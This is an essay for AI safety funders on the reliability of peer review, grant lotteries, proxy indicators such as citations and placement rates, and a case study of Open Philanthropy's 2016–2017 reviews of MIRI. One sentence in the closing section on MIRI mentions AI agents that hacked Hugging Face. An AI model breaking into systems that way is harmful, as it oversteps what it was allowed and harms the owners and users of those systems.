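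Reliability is higher when the proposals vary more in quality. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the average score from three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.6, but among the best two-thirds the estimate fell to zero. Those proposals were closer in quality, so the same amount of reviewer noise hid the differences between them. At one Norwegian funder, the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores for the same proposal were closer together than at the other three funders, yet reliability was the lowest of the four because average scores hardly differed between proposals.

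For AI safety work, the closest evidence comes from NeurIPS. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference's programme, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

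The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed some of the people who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right.

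A newer estimate suggests that these experiments weren't flukes. *The Review Lottery* (2026) measures noise in the reviews of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Its simulated committees of three disagree about as often as the real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

Some of the disputes were about soundness. One committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A funder can ask the applicant and another specialist about a reported flaw, but if a reviewer reports none, the funder can't tell whether the work has no flaws or the reviewer missed them.

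Warnings about harm were even less consistent. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder worried that a project might do harm should ask every reviewer about that risk and follow up even a single warning.

### How many reviewers are enough

If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

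reliability of k reviewers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The derivation sets the total variation in one reviewer's scores at 1, of which r comes from differences between proposals and 1 − r is noise. Averaging k reviewers' scores leaves the proposals' part unchanged but divides the noise by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The proposals' share of the variation in the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula.

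| Reliability of one reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The top row corresponds roughly to Forscher and colleagues' NIH proposals. Single-reviewer reliability at the four Norwegian funders ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of roughly 0.3 if each committee had three reviewers.

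By convention, 0.75 counts as good reliability, and the Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it. An AI safety funder might not find that many willing specialists without conflicts of interest. Each extra reviewer also helps less than the one before. With r at 0.2, the second adds 0.13 to reliability and the tenth only 0.02. Two or three reviewers are sensible for most grants, and five or more for a very large one. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that nothing can agree closely with reviewers who don't agree with each other, which also limits how closely an AI-written review can match theirs.

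The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose r is 0.2, but half of that comes from the quality of the proposals and half from a taste that all the reviewers share, perhaps for fluent proposals from well-known laboratories. In one reviewer's scores, quality then accounts for 0.1 of the variation, the shared taste for 0.1 and individual noise for 0.8. Averaging ten reviewers' scores reduces the noise to 0.08 but leaves the shared taste at 0.1. Quality then accounts for 0.1 out of 0.28, or 36% of the variation, although the formula gives 71%. Adding more reviewers can't raise that share above half.

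Something similar may have happened at NeurIPS in 2014. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in a reviewer's score was shared by all of the paper's reviewers. With r at 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for three reviewers. But the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which implies an r of about 0.3. With 166 papers, chance could explain part of the gap. Reviewers on the same committee had also discussed the papers, which would have brought their scores closer to each other's than to the other committee's.

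Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Forscher and colleagues suspect a milder version of this at NIH, where reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because they were counting publications and past grants, and least about the significance of the research. If all the reviewers of the probe proposal work on probes, the funder might do better to replace one of them with a specialist who doubts the whole approach. The reviewers would probably agree less, but the funder would be more likely to hear about a flaw that people who build probes tend to overlook.

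### Whether high scores predict good results

Reviewers could agree with each other and still be poor at picking research that turns out well. In 2015 Li and Agha analysed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores earned more citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked only at the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored in the top 20%, and found that scores within that group predicted later output poorly. *Research Funding*, which argues for a lottery, describes the scores within that group as barely better than chance.

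Both findings can be true, because scores may distinguish a proposal in the top tenth from one near the middle without distinguishing the 5th percentile from the 15th. NIH often funds only about the top tenth, so its hardest decisions fall where the scores are least informative. Neither analysis could include proposals that NIH rejected, because those never became grants with results to measure.

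Cortes and Lawrence found the same pattern at NeurIPS, concluding that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, review scores did not correlate with later citations. Among the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with better scores did earn more citations. Reviewers also agree more readily about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best.

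Citations are also a crude measure for a funder trying to reduce risk. A probe that one AI company installed could do more good than a widely cited paper that nobody acted on. The evidence shows that scores predict academic influence to some extent, but not whether they predict anything about safety.

Some errors in reviewers' scores are systematic. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues randomly matched evaluators with research proposals at a university, producing 2,130 pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. A funder comparing two proposals should therefore choose reviewers whose expertise is similarly close to each, because a close specialist's score can't be fairly compared with one from someone in a neighbouring field. For an unusual idea, the funder can also ask what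 the field would learn if the project failed, since a low score might reflect only the idea's novelty.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could use a partial lottery instead of a ranking. Reviewers first remove the proposals that are unsound or irrelevant, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Some versions fund the few outstanding proposals before the draw. Suppose 20 teams apply and there is money for eight. If the reviewers reject seven and pick three as clearly the best, the other ten enter a draw for the five remaining grants.

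A draw saves the time a committee would spend on distinctions it can't make, and it prevents the committee from deciding close cases by who knows whom. It also creates a fair comparison, because only chance separated the winners from the losers. Two years later, the funder can check how many of the losing teams did the work anyway, which is direct evidence of counterfactual impact. Five winners and five losers would provide little evidence, but it would accumulate over several rounds.

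The objection to a random draw is that even noisy scores contain some information. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, and three people review each proposal. The top-scoring half would then be about 0.5 standard deviations better than the average proposal. With perfect scores, it would be 0.8 better. A draw among all the proposals would give no improvement, so a funder that skipped the review would lose a good deal. But among proposals that reviewers can't separate, the scores contain very little information, so a draw loses almost nothing. Even those proposals may differ in ways that reviewers weren't asked about, such as whether another donor is likely to pay for them, and an AI safety funder should use those differences before it draws.

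Evidence from real lotteries is mostly about whether people accept them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% approved of the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% would approve of one for other kinds of grant. Applicants who had won funding were more supportive than those who hadn't. Forscher and colleagues cite simulations in which random funding speeds up discovery by supporting projects that reviewers would have passed over, but that result depends on the simulations' assumptions.

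### How AI safety programmes organise review

UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round. It assessed every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. These applicants worked with its staff on their theory of change, plans and budgets before submitting full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals in depth, and 60 won funding.

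Sifting applications before the full expert review makes good use of scarce specialists, who examined only about one application in eight in depth. But it meant that about 700 applications were rejected in the first sift and 41 in the full review. A sound but badly explained idea was most at risk in the first sift. In the full review, staff who had spent weeks improving a proposal might want it to succeed, which is a good reason to have outsiders judge it. Some of those outsiders may have conflicts too, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's money and employs people who work on alignment.

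The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that backs the Alignment Project, publishes more precise rules for its own programmes. The programme director and at least three expert reviewers assess each proposal, and two of the reviewers must come from outside the agency. ARIA can add reviewers if someone has a conflict of interest or it needs other expertise. The reviewers score the proposals, then meet the director to discuss each one, and the director makes the final recommendations. Because the reviewers score before they meet, ARIA could check how much they agreed before they influenced each other.

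Schmidt Sciences uses both staff and external reviewers for its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, and asks them to judge proposals "holistically", weighing everything together rather than adding up points. It lists fit with its research agenda, scientific rigour and potential impact as separate considerations, so a reviewer can say that a project is sound but irrelevant. But each consideration is broad. Rigour, for instance, covers whether a proposal is technically sound, well motivated and able to produce general insight. The probe proposal might be well motivated but unsound, and a single answer on rigour would not show that.

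A programme of this size could check how consistent its decisions are with little extra work. In 2021, NeurIPS had a tenth of its papers reviewed twice, which added about 10% to the reviewers' workload. If the Alignment Project had sent ten of its 101 full proposals to a second set of reviewers and a second board, it would have had a rough idea of how many decisions depended on who did the reviewing.

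## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tried to find out whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was doing useful research. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews it had commissioned, and MIRI published what it had predicted the reviewers would say, so outsiders can follow the decision almost step by step.

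MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research on an agenda called Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a full mathematical account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. They argued that without one, designers would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

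One of MIRI's research topics was logical uncertainty. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. Because the digit is fixed, under standard probability theory the chance is either 0 or 1, but a sensible person would say about one in ten. MIRI was looking for a rigorous theory that would justify that answer.

MIRI's work didn't always fit an academic subfield. Open Philanthropy knew of few people who clearly had the background to judge it, and most of them were close to MIRI. A commentator later named eight people the funder could have asked. But two had written or co-written papers under review, and three, including one of those two, went on to join MIRI.

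### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave two groups of reviewers different questions. He asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning. He asked Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

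In the form for outside reviewers, reproduced in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), Open Philanthropy also asked how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, and suggested answers such as a month's work for a graduate student. A non-specialist could learn directly from the answers to this question.

The fifth result, called logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it to one adviser, Paul Christiano, and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. At the end, the advisers met for a day with Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, who had published a critique of MIRI in 2012.

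The four advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) were probably less independent of each other than the professors were. MIRI (2016) pointed out that all four had just written a paper together, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work related to it. They were therefore comparing MIRI's approach with one of their own. In a review, one adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt among the better approaches, but acknowledged that the selection was biased. Christiano and Dewey also had ties to MIRI, because both had worked with it.

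### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively little progress so far. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the reviewed results were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. Some readers took the comparison as a count of papers, but one of the advisers denied this.

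A paper on making predictions when feedback arrives late received the harshest reviews. One professor thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and said MIRI's proof had several errors. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later said the proof had taken less than a week.

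The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They built a tool in HOL, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. The tool lets a system reason about the reliability of proofs in a system like itself. The outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research", because real AI systems probably wouldn't reason by proving theorems.

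The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood something the others missed, or absorbed MIRI's assumptions while working with it, and it isn't possible to tell which from the reviews.

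### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

Hardly any of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money depended on the papers being good. It thought that its assessment might be wrong, and that few other funders would support such unusual work. It also thought MIRI might bring more people and ideas into the field, and some of MIRI's staff had begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. A past contribution is a weak reason to expect future ones, but Open Philanthropy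 thought MIRI had done good before in ways that were hard to predict.

Beckstead and his colleagues felt they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal their attitude accurately. Other donors may have taken the signal more strongly than Open Philanthropy intended. Four days before the end of its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35–60% of what it had expected based on past fundraisers. He didn't know why donations were low. If donors gave less because they thought Open Philanthropy would now fund MIRI, the grant added less than $500,000 to MIRI's budget.

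### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016) published the predictions and his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

| Paper | Forecast: good / middling / bad | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|
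| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | Very favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer found the results uninteresting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic Convergence (the paper on late feedback) | 8% / 57% / 35% | One found errors in the proofs, the other thought the paper added very little |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

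Soares was right about the general tone, but he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After a professor reported errors in the proof about late feedback, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

MIRI also predicted more broadly that reviewers would be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for, and thought this would probably happen whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would be impressed by real progress 30% of the time and by work without progress 10% of the time. An unimpressed review is then 70% likely if there was real progress and 90% likely if there wasn't, so it would lower a 50% probability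 of real progress only to 44%. If reviewers were instead impressed by real progress 70% of the time, the same review would lower it to 25%.

Even with the numbers that favour MIRI, five independent negative reviews would lower the probability to 22%, but reviewers who all lack the same background knowledge aren't independent.

A funder shouldn't accept such a prediction just because it came true, since weak research would also get bad reviews. Parts of the record count against MIRI's explanation. The HOL reviewer understood unfamiliar work and admired it. An error in a proof is an error regardless of the paper's purpose. Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours and long conversations with MIRI. One critic argued that poor research was a much better explanation than a failure to communicate.

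Other parts of the record support MIRI. Soares correctly predicted that reviewers would complain about missing standard simplifications in the paper on late feedback, and he had a technical reason for leaving them out. He also regarded that paper and the one on inductive coherence as a single result. Each describes a form of good reasoning about mathematics, and MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the obvious ways of achieving the two. The outside reviewers judged the papers separately, but one adviser noticed the conflict and could imagine it leading to something more exciting.

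According to MIRI, this is roughly what happened, and the two papers led directly to logical induction. The reviews were therefore better evidence of how difficult and correct the papers were than of where they might lead. An applicant can reduce this problem by saying which papers belong together, so that the funder can give them to the same reviewer.

### Dewey's doubts

Dewey gave his own view in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of this kind to design a real AI system or fix one. He was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI if they had little other safety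 research to draw on.

He then halved that to about 10% because he saw a more promising alternative in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. But he respected MIRI's staff, some of whom were much more optimistic, and thought there was more than a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

Dewey thought MIRI's unfamiliar writing style and its position outside academia only partly explained why researchers had stayed away. The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and aims accurately, and he would have expected vaguer, more dismissive reviews if the style had put them off.

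He also knew of a counterexample, MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it. There he could rely on a handful of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it, but he had no comparable group for the research on reasoning.

Soares blamed himself for part of the disagreement. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down his understanding of MIRI's thinking, and Soares discovered that many of his own explanations had not come across. He concluded that he should have asked Dewey to explain the ideas back to him much more often. Any funder can check its understanding without machine-learning knowledge by sending the applicant a one-page summary of the applicant's theory of change before commissioning reviews. This prevents reviewers from spending their time on a misunderstanding.

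Dewey wanted the research to continue so that evidence about it could accumulate. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### $3.75 million and one anonymous review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner than expected. It had by then made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. A machine-learning researcher had also written a very positive review of "Logical Induction", the paper based on the confidential result.

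The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning generally and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualities who was as excited about MIRI's research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presented the decision as a more favourable view of MIRI's technical output. But Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, based on the balance of its advisers' views. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

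A funder that seeks small chances of very large benefits doesn't need most specialists to agree. If MIRI was right that few reviewers would recognise good work of this kind, one enthusiastic review could also count for more than several lukewarm ones. On the invented numbers above, a favourable review from a reviewer chosen in advance triples the odds of real progress, from 1:1 to 3:1.

The strength of the review as evidence also depends on how Open Philanthropy found the reviewer. If a funder asks 12 independent specialists and learns only that at least one was impressed, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4, because a group that size would probably include one enthusiast anyway. If it also learns that the other 11 read the same paper and were unimpressed, the odds fall to about a fifth of their original value. In its short explanation, Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it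 had asked about "Logical Induction".

A philosopher of science made the fullest criticism of the grant in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a forum post that assumed AI safety was worth funding. She objected that the grant was more than seven times the size of the first but came with a far shorter explanation. It was also more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council, one of Europe's most prestigious awards. No peer-reviewed journal had published "Logical Induction". She wanted a panel of experts to judge the methods as well as the topic, and preferred competitive open calls.

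When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She wrote to MIRI about its publications and got no answer. In a public discussion in 2016, MIRI staff had said that they were submitting "Logical Induction" to journals, but that one advantage of working outside academia was that they could choose problems without worrying about publication.

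That is a fair defence of MIRI's choice of problems, but it doesn't help a funder who can't judge the results. The demand for a panel is less convincing, because panels tend to mark down novel work and the professors who reviewed the earlier papers in 2016 had already given something close to a panel's verdict. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews with permission in 2016, and it could have required the new reviewer to let it publish at least a summary. It could also have sent the paper to two more specialists without telling them about the first opinion. At the rates used earlier for the probe proposal, that would have cost a few thousand dollars.

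Another outsider had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than its last. He lost, and concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had changed mainly because of one review that he couldn't read.

### Which judgements can be checked now

The advisers' 20 years run until 2036. Halfway through, they look right about the method, since the systems that AI safety funders worry about, including the agents that hacked Hugging Face, were built with deep learning. The probes, evaluations and monitors that funders now pay for don't depend on a theory of logical uncertainty. This supports the advisers' forecast, although someone could still find a use for a result in the next ten years.

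The forecast is a poor test of who was right in 2016, because MIRI largely shared it. Soares didn't expect people to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He disagreed with the advisers about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The past decade is evidence against his view on the second point, because the field has stayed with deep learning. The first question is still open. If nobody can make very capable systems safe without understanding how they reason, MIRI will have been right about the danger, even if its research did nothing to reduce it.

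One reviewer's forecast about the paper on late feedback now looks less accurate. The professor who thought a student could derive the paper's results in a day or two also didn't believe it would lead to significant further work. MIRI says it led to "Logical Induction" within months, and a leading specialist then rated that paper very highly. The professor may well have judged the difficulty of the results correctly but underestimated what they would lead to.

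In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable, and that it would probably want that case to be easier to evaluate. It later added $2.65 million to the 2017 grant, while its view of the basic pros and cons remained much the same, and gave another $7.7 million in 2020. The four general grants totaled about $14.6 million.

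MIRI's research also became harder for outsiders to evaluate. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris wrote that most of his technical work there was part of MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" research. A funder who wanted to repeat the 2016 exercise would have needed MIRI's permission to show this work to outside reviewers.

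## Proxy indicators and scoring rubrics

A funder who can't find a specialist, or who wants a check on one, often falls back on proxy indicators. These are observable signs, such as citations or past output, that stand in for a quality nobody can observe directly. A proxy is informative only if it appears more often with good work than with bad. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

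likelihood ratio = P(sign, given good work) ÷ P(sign, given bad work)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in four proposals is good, so the odds are 1 to 3. Of the teams with good proposals, 60% have published at a leading machine-learning conference, compared with 30% of the rest. Teams with good proposals are therefore twice as likely to have a conference paper, so having one raises the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. They are 0.57 times as likely to lack one (40% ÷ 70%), so lacking one lowers the probability to 16%.

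Suppose applicants learn that the funder looks for papers, and weaker teams get their names onto other people's papers until half of these teams have one. The ratio falls to 1.2, and a paper raises the probability only to 29%, even though the good teams are as good as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If every applicant has a doctorate, having one doesn't help the funder choose among them. The signs also overlap. A degree from a famous university makes a job at an AI company more likely, and both make a conference paper more likely, so a funder who counts all three is partly counting the same thing three times, as with echoed endorsements.

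### Papers, citations and credentials

Citations show that other researchers found a paper worth mentioning, which is some evidence of competence and much weaker evidence that the work reduces a risk. MATS, a training programme, advertises more than 160 papers by its fellows, over 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40, meaning that 40 of the papers have at least 40 citations each. An earlier MATS announcement listed 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32. These totals can only go up, so any programme that keeps running will report better ones every year. The number of papers per person is more informative. MATS has had about 500 fellows and produced roughly one paper for every three of them, and some of the mentors who co-wrote those papers might have done the work anyway.

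Researchers can raise their publication and citation counts by splitting one result into several papers, trading citations with friends or choosing a crowded topic. Good work may also have few citations or none, because citations take years to accumulate and unpublished work doesn't get any. Unpublished work includes confidential research, like much of what MIRI did after 2017, and tests of dangerous abilities that would be unsafe to publish.

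A publication record is still worth reading. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of data from five cohorts, found that reviewers' assessments of applicants' publication records gave the most consistent signal across cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS, but in three cohorts they had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

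The test could be useless for ranking fellows and still be useful for screening 2,200 applicants, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. Most of them had presumably done well on the test, and anyone admitted with a poor score probably had other strengths. A funder who checks which proxies predicted success among its past grantees has the same problem, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done.

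Credentials are more useful for ruling people out than for choosing between them. Constantin, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assumes in *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications* that almost all qualified applicants for a research grant have a doctorate and a research post, or are studying for a doctorate. She uses such quick checks partly because some applicants invent identities. If 90% of good applicants and 60% of weak ones meet the standard, meeting it multiplies the odds that an applicant is good by only 1.5, but failing it divides them by four. The 90% is probably too high for AI safety, where funders pay students and engineers to change fields. For these applicants, it makes more sense to ask whether their earlier work impressed people in their old field.

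A famous former employer shows that a demanding organisation once hired the applicant, but not what they did there or why they left. A funder can ask about both. Early impressions of talent are also unreliable. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely moved, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

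### Past output and adoption

Finished work is better evidence than a degree, especially for people outside well-known institutions. Constantin gives credit for a list of concrete achievements with links to the results. She also favours "technical" work because it shows a rare skill that is hard to fake, but adds that mathematics and software are weaker evidence of that skill now that AI tools help with both. The likelihood ratio of a polished code repository is falling because more weak teams can produce one. Applicants can also take credit for a group's work, so it helps to ask a co-author who did what.

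A funder who insists on past output will miss people with a first idea. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) uses the example of MATS, which began as a student side project with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. The letter dates the first grant, of $250,000, to 2019, but the funder's own records differ. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* describes a grant of about $1 million for the second cohort, which followed support given in November 2021. That earlier support appears to be a $195,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy describes as following a grant in May 2021. The first grant for MATS was therefore probably $195,000 in late 2021, unless the letter's figure includes money for the student group that ran it.

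A funder following a rule based on track record would have turned MATS down on either date. But Coefficient chose this example because it succeeded. To know whether funding student side projects is a good policy, a funder would need to know how many similar grants failed.

Adoption by other researchers is harder to fake than citations, because using a tool takes more effort than mentioning it. If three outside groups run the team's earlier probe on their own models, it probably works at least well enough to be worth their time. Download counts and letters of support are weaker evidence, because a friend can quickly supply either. A funder can ask the team for the name of one user, then call that person and ask what they would do if the tool disappeared.

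Adoption is a poor guide to the value of work whose users don't exist yet, such as basic theory, and of safety measures that cost companies money. Grantmakers who rely on it can also favor commercially useful work over work that improves safety. AI companies widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it made their products much more useful. But safety researchers still disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety.

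### When funders copy each other

Another funder's support is good evidence if that funder investigated the project, but almost no evidence if it deferred to someone else. Applicants have a strong incentive to list their backers without saying which of them investigated. After being refused funding, the head of one advocacy group learned that a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had mainly deferred to people in Washington.

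Copying can produce complete agreement even if every funder reasons well. Suppose ten funders consider a project in turn, starting from even odds, and each can see the earlier decisions. Each funder's own reading of the proposal is right 70% of the time. If the first two approve, the third should approve even if its own reading is negative, because two favourable readings outweigh one unfavourable one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and should also approve, as should the other six. The first two funders will both misjudge 9% of bad projects, and each of those projects will get all ten approvals. If the funders decided separately, about six bad projects in a million would get all ten.

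Economists call this an information cascade. Refusals cascade too, so all ten would turn down 9% of good projects. The danger is greater in a field where one foundation supplies over half the money, because everyone looks at its decision first. A refusal from that foundation may have little to do with a project's quality. A former Coefficient grantmaker says he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or left waiting because staff had no time to evaluate them. Lobbying groups have a further problem, since US donors get less favourable tax treatment for supporting them.

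A funder can guard against copying other funders' decisions by writing down its own view before it asks who else is paying. It can then ask each backer, "Did you investigate this yourselves, and did you already know what anyone else had decided?"

### What MATS's placement rate shows

Training programmes usually report how many of their graduates found jobs in the field. Coefficient Giving's letter says that over 80% of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. In a footnote, chief executive Alexander Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. MATS itself gives 80% only for alumni who graduated before 2025, and doesn't specify that the work is full-time. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis, reports higher figures from a 2025 survey, in which 83–100% of respondents in each listed cohort had a link to an AI safety organisation. It warns that engaged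 alumni were more likely to answer.

The letter also says that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants. In summer 2025 it admitted 4% of everyone who started an application and 7% of those who completed every stage. People who get through such a competition are talented and want to work on AI safety, so many would probably have found jobs in the field without MATS. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The 80% therefore reflects both what MATS taught its fellows and what they were like when they arrived.

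To separate the two, a funder needs to know what happened to similar people who didn't take part. The best comparison group is applicants who just missed a place. According to the selection analysis, MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. Eighteen months after the decision, someone could use public profiles to compare the share of waitlisted people who never got a place and now work in AI safety with the share among the lowest-ranked people who did get one, using the same definition for both. If the rate were 80% for those who got a place and 75% for those who didn't, MATS would have added about 5 percentage points; if the second rate were 30%, it would have added about 50.

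Thomas-Walters proposes a more careful version called a regression discontinuity, which uses all applicants' scores and looks for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff. It relies on applicants just above and below the cutoff being almost equally good. She checked 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. ML4Good, another training programme, then published an assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

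A single cohort is too small for a precise answer. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. The comparison could detect a gap of 30 points but not one of 10, so programmes would need to pool their data or combine several years. Some of the near misses will also have joined a different fellowship, so the comparison would show what MATS adds when other fellowships are available, and would understate what all of them achieve together.

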